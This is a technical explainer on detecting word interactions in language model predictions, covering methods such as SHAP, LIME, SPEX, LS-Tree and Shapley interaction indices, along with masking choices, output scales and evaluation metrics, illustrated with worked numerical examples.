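# Finding which words act together in a language model's prediction, and building hierarchical explanations without a parser

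## What it means for words to act together in a prediction

In machine learning, explaining a prediction means identifying which parts of the input, usually words when the input is text, led the model to its output. Words act together, or interact, when their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. In negation, for example, "good" raises the score of a film review but "not good" lowers it, and the effect of "not" on its own doesn't account for the size of the drop. The best-known explanation tools return one number per word, so they cannot represent an effect that belongs to a pair of words.

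### What a text model returns, and what hiding a word does

A text classifier returns a score for each of a few fixed labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The score may be a probability or a logit, the unbounded number from which the model computes the probability. A language model returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and produces text by adding one token after another. We have to reduce its answer to a single number before we can say what raised or lowered that number. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding interactions in long inputs, uses the logit of the positive class for a sentiment classifier. For generated text, it uses a measure of how probable the original answer remains when part of the input is missing.

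In nearly all of this work, researchers divide the input into n features, such as words or sentences, that can each be kept or masked. They mask some features, by deleting them or replacing them with a neutral token, and run the model again. Each run is one model call, and the value function v(S) is the number the model returns when only the features in the set S remain. In an example from Kang and colleagues, masking "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" changes the classifier's output from positive to negative. The number of possible masked versions grows from 64 for this six-word sentence to more than a million for a sentence of twenty words.

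The table below gives invented scores for a sentiment classifier applied to "never fails to impress". Positive values favour the positive label. The table omits "to" because hiding it has no effect.

| Words kept (S) | v(S) | Sum of the single-word values |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 |
| impress | 2 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 | −3 |
| never, impress | 1 | 1 |
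| fails, impress | −1 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | −1 |

The single-word values for "never" and "fails" add up to −3. The model outputs 1 when both words are present, so the interaction between them is 1 − (−3) = 4. "Never" and "impress" do not interact, and "fails" and "impress" have a weak interaction of −1. With all three words present, the output is 4 more than the sum of the single-word values. The pairs account for 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 of that, which leaves an interaction of 1 for the three words as a group. This interaction has order 3, where order is the number of features in an interaction. Formal interaction indices differ in how they divide such remainders among groups.

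### Why one score per word breaks down

LIME and SHAP are the standard examples of marginal attribution, in which each feature gets one score and groups get none. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, draws random masked versions of the text, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The coefficients are the word scores. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, rests on a different idea: add the words one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each word brings when it arrives. Lundberg and Lee showed that both methods use the same form of explanation,

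g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, and φᵢ is its score. No term in this formula switches on only when two particular words are both there.

In the invented phrase, adding "never" changes the output by −1 if it comes first, by −1 after "impress", by 3 after "fails" and by 4 after both. Its average over the six orderings is about 1.33. The averages for "fails" and "impress" are about −0.17 and 1.83. The three scores add up to 3, the model's actual output, as SHAP guarantees. But "never" now looks like praise, although alone it lowers the output, and "fails" looks irrelevant, although adding it changes the output by at least 2 in every ordering. The scores also predict an output of about 1.67 for "fails" and "impress" without "never", while the output in the table is −1.

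A cruder method, which hides one word at a time and records how much the output falls, does no better. It gives 4 to "never" and 2 each to "fails" and "impress", a total of 8 for an output of 3. Kang and colleagues report the same pattern for the full sentence, where marginal methods give positive credit to both "never" and "fails". Someone who saw only those scores would expect "fails" to make any review more positive.

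Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input being explained. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model and showing the result to the user.

This error can also lead people to change the wrong words when they try to fix a model's failure. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the trolley problem, the moral puzzle about diverting a runaway tram, with the ambiguity removed so that "True" was clearly the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got it right 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the failure to individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. SPEX identified a group of four words, made up of two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever".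 Replacing all four with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This example covers only one puzzle and one model, so it can't show how often single-word scores are misleading, but the researchers did test the explanations by changing the words and checking the model's answers.

### From a list of groups to a hierarchy

Measuring the effects of three words and all their interactions produces seven numbers: three for single words, three for pairs and one for the trio. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of contributing features, and the number of interactions grows faster than the number of features.

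A hierarchical explanation is a nested set of word groups, running from single words up to the whole text, with a score for each group. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, illustrate it with the review "a waste of good performance", which a classifier labelled negative. LIME picks out "waste". Contextual decomposition, a method that computes phrase scores from the inside of certain networks, picks out "waste of". Neither result accounts for "good", which looks like evidence for a positive label. Their own method, HEDGE, builds its hierarchy by splitting the text from the top down. Its most important group is "waste of good", and a reader can follow how the surrounding words outweigh "good" as the phrases grow. A flat list could also include "waste of good", but it would not show the steps by which a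 favourable word ended up inside an unfavourable phrase.

A nested hierarchy can include only one of two pairs that share a word. In the invented example, one hierarchy joins "never" and "fails" first, for a score of 1, and then adds "impress" to reach 3. Another joins "fails" and "impress" first, for −1, and then adds "never" to reach 3. All these scores come from the same table, but both pairs contain "fails", so each hierarchy must leave one of them out.

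Detecting groups of words and arranging them are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. Detecting groups means finding which sets of words have a joint effect in the model, a factual question that further model calls can help answer. Arranging means choosing a few of those groups and presenting them readably, which depends on human readers as well as the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an interaction between two single tokens may convey little by itself, and cites earlier work in which explanations made of coherent phrases proved more plausible. A method can detect groups well but present them in a form nobody can use, or it can produce a clean tree that omits the strongest interaction in the text.

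### Borrowing the structure from grammar

Linguists already nest the words of a sentence with a parse tree, a grammatical analysis that divides the sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), "The reader reviewed the paper" splits into a noun phrase, "The reader", and a verb phrase, "reviewed the paper", which contains the noun phrase "the paper". A person or a separate program called a parser produces this analysis, without any input from the model being explained.

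Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, build an explanation on such a tree. Their method makes one model call for each node, keeping only the words under that node, and then finds the word scores ψᵢ that best reproduce all the results by addition. In symbols, it minimises the sum over all nodes S of

[v(S) − Σᵢ∈S ψᵢ]².

They define interaction as departure from linearity. To measure it for a phrase, they fit the word scores twice, once with the phrase and once without it. Both fits exclude every larger phrase that contains it. If the words add up, the phrase adds no information and the scores don't change. The signed version of their measure is the change in the sum of the word scores.

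In the usual grammatical analysis, "never" modifies the phrase "fails to impress". With "to" left out, the tree has five nodes: three words, the phrase, and the whole. Fitting all five gives 0.75 for "never", −1.75 for "fails" and 2.25 for "impress", which total 1.25. Without the top node, the scores become −1, −2.33 and 1.67, which total −1.67. The interaction at the top node, where "never" joins "fails to impress", is the difference between these totals, about 2.92. The same procedure gives −0.67 for "fails to impress". LS-Tree correctly locates a strong reversal at "never", but it cannot report the pair "never fails", the strongest interaction in the table, because grammar does not treat those two words as a phrase.

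Chen and Jordan tried the method on sentiment classifiers. For the review "Funny but perilously slight", the highest-scoring interaction in BERT, a language model from 2018, was between "funny" and "but perilously slight". Across a collection of film-review sentences, the phrases in which "but" set up its contrast scored 2.1 times as high as BERT's average node. A purely linear model scored zero on the same phrases, as expected. The phrase around "not" scored 1.7 times the average, but "not" alone scored 4.4 times the average, so BERT had attached a lot of sentiment to the word itself. Chen and Jordan suspect that "not" occurs more often in one class of review than in the other.

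### The case for parses, and for doing without

This approach has two advantages. Chen and Jordan argue that people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as an explanation, and phrases are combinations people already recognise. The search is also much smaller, because a twenty-word sentence has over a million subsets of words but only 39 nodes in a tree that always splits in two.

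Some evidence also suggests that language models handle text in phrases. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2024) showed people and ChatGPT one example of a sentence with a phrase removed, then asked them to shorten a new sentence in the same way, with no mention of grammar. On matched English and Chinese sentences, ChatGPT removed a complete phrase 87% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese, compared with 93% and 97% for people. All four rates were above chance, and the deletions were enough to reconstruct a tree. But choosing what to delete is a different task from scoring a review, and ChatGPT's lower rate in Chinese is a reason not to assume that the tree is equally present in every setting.

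Results from explanation methods are mixed. SyntaxShap (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) gives each word one score but uses a grammatical tree to limit the word groups it tries. Amara and colleagues kept the top-scoring half of each input and measured how much the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next words changed. With Mistral 7B, SyntaxShap changed these probabilities less than the other methods tested on all three datasets. With the older GPT-2, scoring words by removing them one at a time did better on all three.

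Parsers also make mistakes, and they make more on the texts that sentiment researchers care about. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading parsers score at least 95 on news, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed and wrongly proposed phrases. On reviews, the dedicated parsers in its comparison scored about 84 to 86. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop for one parser, from 95.8 on news to 87.4 across five other kinds of text. GPT-4, which is now an old model, scored 65.0 on the mixed texts when given a few examples. If the parser misplaces a boundary, a method like LS-Tree never runs the model on the correct group of words.

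No parser is available for some texts. Universal Dependencies, a project that collects grammatically annotated text, lists 186 languages on its release page, *Download UD treebanks*, as of November 2025, out of several thousand in use. A sentence grammar also doesn't cover a prompt assembled from ten documents. For longer reviews, Chen and Jordan parsed each sentence separately and joined the trees under one extra node, but they did not consider interactions between sentences.

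Even a perfect parse would describe the language, but the aim is to describe the model. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles and concluded that language models encode a fair amount of grammar. How the models use it is much less clear, since only 19% of the studies intervened on a model to test for causes. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions between pairs of tokens directly, then compared them with grammar. Distance in the text mattered most, with closer tokens interacting more. At a given distance, grammatically close tokens interacted more, and this pattern was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2. Tokens in the same idiom also often interacted more than average.

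Grammar therefore seems to be one of several influences, and its weight varies from model to model. An explanation that starts from a parse can't show that variation, because it would group words according to the parse even for a model that didn't use grammar at all. Finding groups from v(S) alone doesn't require assuming that they follow the parse, and a researcher can still compare them with one later, as Singhvi and colleagues did with their pairs.

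## Setting up the measurement: units, masks and the output to explain

Before searching for interactions, a researcher has to decide what counts as one feature, what should replace a hidden feature, and which number v(S) should return. Each choice can create an interaction or make one disappear, even when the text and the model stay the same.

### Units: from tokens to documents

The smallest unit is the token, but a reader learns little from an interaction between two halves of a surname. Masking part of a word or number can also change the facts in a prompt. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for models that classify table rows written out as text, notes that masking the "5" in "Age: 50" can turn the age into 0. It therefore treats each field's label and value together as one feature.

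Larger units make n smaller. An article of 400 words and 20 sentences has 79,800 pairs of words but only 190 pairs of sentences. Kang and colleagues used words as features for film reviews, but sentences for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Sentences suit HotpotQA because its human annotators marked the supporting facts sentence by sentence. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later used the same two datasets, with reviews of 256 to 512 words and HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences.

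The explanation can't show anything that happens inside a unit. If "Her acting never fails to impress" is one feature, it gets one positive score, and no method can recover the interaction between "never" and "fails". Units are probably too coarse if one of them accounts for nearly the whole effect, and too fine if the scores are scattered over fragments or most masked versions are unreadable.

Not every part of the prompt needs to be a feature. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, suggest not treating fixed template text such as "Context:" as features, and in their question-answering experiments they scored only the context and left the question intact. Scoring only the context saves model calls and keeps the task recognisable, but it rules out finding an interaction between a word in the question and a word in the context.

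### Starting coarse and refining

For long inputs, a researcher can score large units first and then split only the important ones. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) starts by scoring documents, then the sentences of documents that score above a threshold, then the words of high-scoring sentences. In tests on questions with ten documents each, using 100 random orderings of the features and a single GPU, ordinary Shapley estimation took 12 to 20 hours per question. Splitting only the important units cut this time sharply, and also checking whether the model's answer to a masked prompt matched one it had already given brought it down to about an hour or less.

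MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores sentences first, then splits some of them into phrases or words. They split at most three sentences per text in their summarisation experiments, and only the top-scoring sentence in question answering. The other sentences stayed whole, so the final round mixed long and short units. Their variant of LIME makes ten model calls per unit and masks at most three units at a time. For the 400-word article, scoring the 20 sentences takes 200 calls. Splitting one 20-word sentence into words leaves 39 units and adds 390 calls, for a total of 590. Scoring every word from the start would take 4,000. MExGen finds phrases with a grammatical parser, but splitting sentences directly into words avoids relying on a parse to form the groups.

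Both methods produce marginal attributions. A researcher could still use them to choose the units and then run an interaction method on those units, but this can miss strong interactions. If a sentence contains words with large positive and negative scores, its total can be near zero, so the researcher would leave it unsplit even though it may contain the strongest interaction in the text. Splitting a few randomly chosen low-scoring sentences is a quick way to check for this.

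### Masks: what to put in place of a hidden word

Every way of hiding a word produces text unlike the text the model learned from.

A mask token is the natural replacement for a word in BERT's input, because BERT was trained to predict words hidden behind mask tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, arguing that this removes the word's meaning without creating unfamiliar input. That argument is hard to accept for models that generate text from left to right. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, such models never learned a token that means "no information here", and padding tokens are just as unfamiliar to them.

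Even BERT, which is pretrained with mask tokens, may handle them unreliably after fine-tuning as a classifier. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves a single mask token, an input that never appeared in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output for that input depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights, yet every explanation uses that output as its reference point.

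Programs add padding to short inputs so that they can process texts of different lengths together. Chen et al. and Enouen et al. both use padding as a mask. It keeps the other words in position, but models rarely receive inputs with padding in the middle of a sentence.

Deletion adds no strange symbols and works with any model that accepts text. However, the remaining words close up and can form new phrases. Deleting "bad but" from "not bad but good" leaves "not good", a negation that the original text didn't contain. Blocking attention avoids this by keeping all tokens and positions unchanged while stopping the rest of the model from using the chosen word. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) takes this approach, which requires access to the model's internals.

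Replacement words produce more natural text. Chen and colleagues describe drawing substitutes at random from the dataset and averaging the results, but they chose padding because sampling takes more computation. Using twenty substitutes per mask requires twenty times as many model calls. A second language model can suggest words that fit, but it may restore the word the mask was meant to hide. For example, it is likely to fill the gap after "never fails to" with "impress". Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with BERT and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

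### How much the mask matters

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding tokens. They trained ten copies each of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa on two classification tasks, hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured accuracy. Blocking attention and using a mask token worked best. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting tokens was up to 4.72 percentage points less accurate than blocking attention. Averaging over words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Some of that gap may arise because wrongly guessed words add misleading evidence, rather than because the text is unfamiliar.

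Including masked examples in training almost eliminated the differences, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by about 0.7 points. This is a good solution for people who train their own classifier, but it doesn't help explain an existing model, because retraining produces a different model.

Masking can also push predictions towards one label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure this by comparing how often the model predicts each label on masked and intact inputs. Their tests included Llama-3.1-8B answering medical exam questions with some words replaced by a nonsense string. They reduce the bias by fitting a linear correction to the model's logits, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. The correction takes little compute and doesn't change the model, but it needs logits, which some commercial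 services don't provide.

Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias grows with the share of features hidden. This matters for interactions in particular. Suppose two words have no effect at all, but the model's score falls by 0.5 when one word is masked and by 2 when both are. The interaction is then

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither) = 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1,

and it comes entirely from the masking. A warning sign is a similar interaction between nearly all pairs, including pairs of words that have nothing to do with each other.

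The choice of mask sometimes makes little difference. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions in the role of a described person. Deleting the three most influential facts changed 52.9% of answers, and marking them "not recorded" changed 54.3%, though these totals don't show whether the same answers changed. It is sensible to repeat the analysis with a second kind of mask and to distrust any interaction that appears with only one of them.

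### Output: probability or logit

A classifier's probability is easy to understand, but it can't go above 1. A two-class model computes it from the logit z with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which flattens out at both ends. Take two words that each add 2 to a logit starting at 0:

| Words kept | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| first | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
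| second | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| both | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| **interaction** | **0** | **−0.28** | **−0.46** |

On the logit scale, the words' effects add up with no interaction. On the probability scale, their interaction is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.28, which comes entirely from the sigmoid. Taking the logarithm of the probability makes the interaction larger in magnitude. The sign also depends on the starting logit. If it had been −4, the interaction on the probability scale would have been +0.28.

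*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, for log-probability and for log-odds (the logit in a two-class model). *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that the choice of scale also affects single-feature scores. If a model adds up its features on the log-odds scale, a feature's Shapley value on that scale depends only on that feature, but on the probability scale it also depends on all the others.

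The interaction of −0.28 correctly describes the probability, and may be needed to explain why a review crossed a 90% threshold. But it gives no evidence that the model combines the two words in any special way. An interaction that is large in probability but close to zero in logits is produced by the probability scale, so the logit is the better default for finding words that act together. When a classifier returns one logit per class, the difference between two logits is safer than either alone, because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the difference nor the probabilities.

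### Output: generated text

For generated text, researchers usually score the probability of the original answer, as SPEX does. If the answer has L tokens y₁ to y_L, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average log-probability,

v(S) = (1/L) Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt with only S kept, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The model takes the masked prompt and the original answer as input and, without generating new text, returns a probability for each answer token given the ones before it. If these probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36, its log-probability is −1.02, and the average per token is −0.34.

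*DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the sum instead of the average and lets the researcher count only part of the response, such as the final answer. For a fixed answer, the sum is L times the average, so both rank interactions identically. Perplexity is e raised to minus the average, or 1.41 in this example. It rises as the answer becomes less probable, so supporting words get negative scores, and the exponential again makes the scale nonlinear. The negative log-perplexity that Kang and colleagues use is the average log-probability.

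This measure has two weaknesses. If masking shifts probability to a paraphrase of the original answer, the score falls even though the meaning hasn't changed. Some services also return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, and heavily masking the prompt can push the original answer off that list. Choosing what to score is harder for reasoning models and long answers.

When a service returns only text, the researcher has to generate a new answer to each masked prompt and measure its similarity to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several similarity measures with log-probability on small summarisation and question-answering models. Log-probability gave clearly different scores from the rest, and its rankings held up best when judged by other measures, so they recommend it wherever it is available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore, which matches the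 words of two texts by their meaning in context, came closest to log-probability in their summarisation tests.

Generating new answers also adds randomness. In the GPT-5-mini experiment, about 29.5% of answers differed between identical repeated calls, more than half the rate of change after masking. *llmSHAP* (2025) averages several draws for each masked input to reduce this noise. Interactions need more draws than single effects because a pair interaction combines four values of v. If each value has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the interaction has noise with standard deviation 2σ. Running the unmasked prompt several times gives an estimate of σ, and an interaction smaller than about twice its own noise standard deviation could easily be chance.

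### Measuring how good an explanation is

Researchers mostly compare explanations with two measures. The first, faithfulness or R², treats the explanation as a surrogate: a formula v̂(S) that predicts the model's output for any mask. It is

R² = 1 − Σ [v(S) − v̂(S)]² / Σ [v(S) − v̄]²,

where v̄ is the average output and both sums run over the same masks. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Since nobody can run all 2ⁿ masks on a long text, Kang and colleagues test on 10,000 random masks per text and Butler and colleagues on 1,000.

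The eight invented outputs for "never fails to impress" have an average of 0.375, and their squared distances from it add up to 19.875. The SHAP scores of 1.33, −0.17 and 1.83 leave squared errors that add up to 20.67, so R² = 1 − 20.67/19.875 = −0.04, slightly worse than always guessing the average. The best possible formula with one score per word and a constant reaches only 0.47. If we take the three single-word values from the table and add the interaction of 4 between "never" and "fails", the only error left is 1, for "fails" and "impress" together, and R² rises to 0.95. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP also scored below 0 on real texts in the earlier SPEX experiments.

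AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is a test of removal. For N texts,

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) − p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ without its top k% of words)],

where ŷᵢ is the label the model predicted for the intact text xᵢ. Higher is better. If the invented scores are logits, the full phrase has a positive probability of 0.95. SHAP ranks "impress" first, and removing it lowers the probability to 0.73, a fall of 0.22. Hiding one word at a time ranks "never" first, and removing that lowers it to 0.27, a fall of 0.68. If the same method produced a fall of 0.10 on a second text, its AOPC over the two would be 0.39.

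AOPC depends only on how the scores rank the words. Multiplying every score by ten would leave AOPC unchanged but would ruin R², which depends on the size of every score and on how the scores combine. AOPC also can't use interaction scores directly, so Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, had to divide each group's score equally among its words before calculating it.

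The choice of mask also matters in this test, because "removing" a word can mean deleting it or padding over it. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) identifies this as the main difference between published versions of the test. In that paper, Ju and colleagues used both on BERT's predictions for film reviews, removing the top 10% of words. With padding, hiding one word at a time scored 34.8 (in percentage points) and L-Shapley, a version of SHAP that masks only nearby words, scored 31.9. With deletion, L-Shapley did better, scoring 38.8 against 34.6. HEDGE likewise did better than LIME with padding (34.3 against 32.8) and worse with deletion (34.0 against 36.6).

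## Scoring interactions and searching every group in short texts

Once a researcher has chosen the units, the mask and the output, v(S) has a definite value for every set of words S. Interactions can be calculated from these values, but the result depends on which other words are visible. In the invented example, "never" and "fails" have an interaction of 4 when "impress" is hidden and 5 when it is visible. An interaction index is a rule that combines these results into one score per group. Researchers use several indices, which differ mainly in how much weight they give each result.

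### One group in one context

All the indices start from the discrete derivative. It needs a group of words, S, and a context, T, which is a set of other words that stay visible throughout. For a pair of words i and j,

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T + i + j) − v(T + i) − v(T + j) + v(T).

For "never" and "fails", this gives the familiar 4 with nothing else visible, and 3 − 1 − (−1) + 2 = 5 with "impress" visible. A group of any size follows the same pattern:

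Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over every subset L of S.

The interaction score adds up the model's outputs for every subset of the group's words, from none to all, with a minus sign when an odd number of the words is missing. A pair takes four model calls, a triple takes eight, and a group of five takes 32.

A positive derivative means that the words raise the output more together than their separate effects would suggest. A negative derivative often means that the words are redundant, as when "superb" already determines the label and adding "excellent" changes little. It can also mean that one word weakens another's effect. For example, "impress" raises the output by 2 on its own but only by 1 after "fails", so the pair's derivative is −1.

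Whether a search detects a group can depend on the context. Suppose the output changes only when three particular words are all present. If every word outside the pair being tested is hidden, each pair among the three has a derivative of zero, and a search through pairs finds nothing. If the rest of the text is visible, all three pairs show the full effect, so a single three-word interaction looks like three pairwise ones.

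### Averaging over contexts

The Möbius coefficient, also known as the Harsanyi dividend, uses only the empty context, in which the rest of the text is hidden. It measures what a group adds beyond everything its smaller parts add. For any set of words, the coefficients of all the groups inside it add up exactly to the model's output for that set (minus the output for empty text, which is 0 here). The single-word values and interactions already worked out for the invented phrase are its Möbius coefficients.

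The empty context is also the one least like real text. Masking bias grows with the share of words hidden, so it is probably worst here. Noise also grows with group size, because a coefficient for k words combines 2ᵏ outputs. Its noise is 2^(k/2) times that of a single output, or about 5.7 times for a group of five. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm of this kind was efficient in theory but failed in practice because it amplified noise.

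The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens defined in 1999, averages over every possible context:

I(S) = Σ [t! (n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!] Δ_S(T), summed over all contexts T,

where s is the number of words in the group and t the number in the context. The weights amount to a simple lottery: pick a context size at random, then pick a context of that size at random. The index answers the question: how strongly do these words act together, on average, as the rest of the text fills in? For a single word it is the ordinary SHAP score. The Banzhaf interaction index leaves out the draw for size and gives all 2^(n−s) contexts equal weight, so it answers the same question for a text in which each other word has an even chance of being hidden.

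"Never" and "fails" have only two possible contexts, so both indices give (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5. On longer texts, the indices weight contexts differently. In a text of 20 words, a pair has 18 other words around it. The Shapley index gives a weight of 1/19 to the context with all 18 visible and the same weight to the context with none visible. The Banzhaf index gives each of these 1/262,144, and puts about 90% of its weight on contexts of 6 to 12 words. It therefore mostly describes text with about half its words missing, rather than the full sentence the reader wanted explained.

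### Making the scores add up

When each word gets one score, four conditions determine a single formula, the Shapley value. Scores must add when two models are added together (linearity), interchangeable words must get equal scores (symmetry), a word with no effect must get zero (dummy), and the scores must sum to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty text (efficiency). *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that these conditions no longer determine a single formula when groups of words also get scores, so every interaction index has to drop one of them or add another requirement.

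The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency, so its scores can't be read as shares of the prediction. In the example, the single-word scores add up to the model's output of 3, but the pairs add another 4.5 and the trio 1, for a total of 8.5. Bordt and von Luxburg proposed a correction in 2023, called k-Shapley values. When the explanation stops at pairs, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from each of the pair's two words. "Never" falls from 1.33 to −1.17 and "fails" from −0.17 to −2.17, and the single-word and pair scores together total 3.

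The Shapley-Taylor index limits an explanation to groups up to a maximum size. Groups below the maximum keep their Möbius coefficients, and groups at the maximum share everything left over. With a maximum of 2, the index splits the trio's interaction of 1 equally among the three pairs, so "never, fails" rises from 4 to 4.33. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the largest groups too much and makes both the large and the small groups less useful.

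Their own index, Faith-Shap, uses regression to find the scores, up to a chosen order, that best reproduce the model's outputs on masked text. The fit must be exact on the full text and on the empty text, and the masks in between are weighted as in SHAP. For the phrase, with a maximum order of 2, the fit is off by only 1/6 on every partly masked version, and R² is 0.99.

| Group | Möbius | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor (order 2) | Faith-Shap (order 2) |
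|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | 1.33 | 1.25 | −1 | −1.17 |
| fails | −2 | −0.17 | −0.25 | −2 | −2.17 |
| impress | 2 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.83 |
| never, fails | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.33 | 4.5 |
| never, impress | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| fails, impress | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| **total** | **3** | **8.5** | **8.25** | **3** | **3** |

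All five indices rank "never, fails" far ahead of the other pairs. They differ more on single words; "never" looks favourable in two columns and unfavourable in three. In this example, at least, the choice of index matters more for interpreting the word scores than for finding the strongest pair.

Faith-Shap gives the same numbers here as the corrected Shapley scores, but the two needn't agree on longer texts. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out a drawback of Faith-Shap: its scores depend on the maximum order. If we allow groups of three, its score for "never, fails" drops from 4.5 to 4, although the model hasn't changed. The Shapley interaction index stays at 4.5.

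### What exhaustive search costs

Computing exact Shapley or Banzhaf interactions requires the model's output on every possible mask. At ten model calls a second, this takes 29 hours for a text of 20 words and more than three years for a text of 30 words. The same outputs can be used to compute every index for every group, without any more model calls.

The number of groups is a separate cost, and grows with the order:

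| Features | Masks (2ⁿ) | Pairs | Triples | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,384 | 91 | 364 | 2,002 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75,287,520 |

Measuring interactions in only one context makes much longer texts practical. Computing the Möbius coefficients of all pairs among 100 words takes 5,051 model calls: one with no words visible, 100 with one word visible and 4,950 with two. Computing them for all groups of five would take over 79 million calls.

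### Estimating every score from a sample of masks

A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible masks, so the usual approach is to run the model on a random sample of them. An older method, permutation sampling, puts the words in a random order and adds them one at a time. For the Shapley interaction index, each ordering gives information only about groups whose words are adjacent in it. With 14 words, each ordering therefore covers only 13 of the 91 pairs.

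*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula so that each output contributes to every group's score. An output's weight in a group's score depends only on how many words are visible and how many of those belong to the group. In the invented phrase, the output with "never" and "impress" visible has a weight of +1/2 in that pair's score and −1/2 in the scores for the other two pairs. SHAP-IQ runs the model on all the very small and very large sets of words, since there are few of them, and samples from the sizes in between. The estimates are correct on average, and the chance of a large error shrinks in proportion to the number of samples.

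Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews of 14 tokens each with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and computed the exact scores from all 16,384 masks for comparison. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling for the Shapley and Shapley-Taylor indices, but less accurate than solving the regression directly for Faith-Shap. In one example review, the strongest positive groups include "is, not", "not, bad" and "'ll, love, this".

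*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces the noise by sorting the samples. For each group, it keeps a separate average for every combination of context size and visible members of the group, then combines the averages. Outputs within one category tend to be similar, so fewer samples give a steady average. For an image of two Labradors cut into 16 patches, it used 5,000 model calls to produce scores that looked almost identical to the exact ones, which took 65,536 calls. Patches showing different parts of a face, such as eyes and a mouth, had positive interactions, while patches showing the same part had negative ones.

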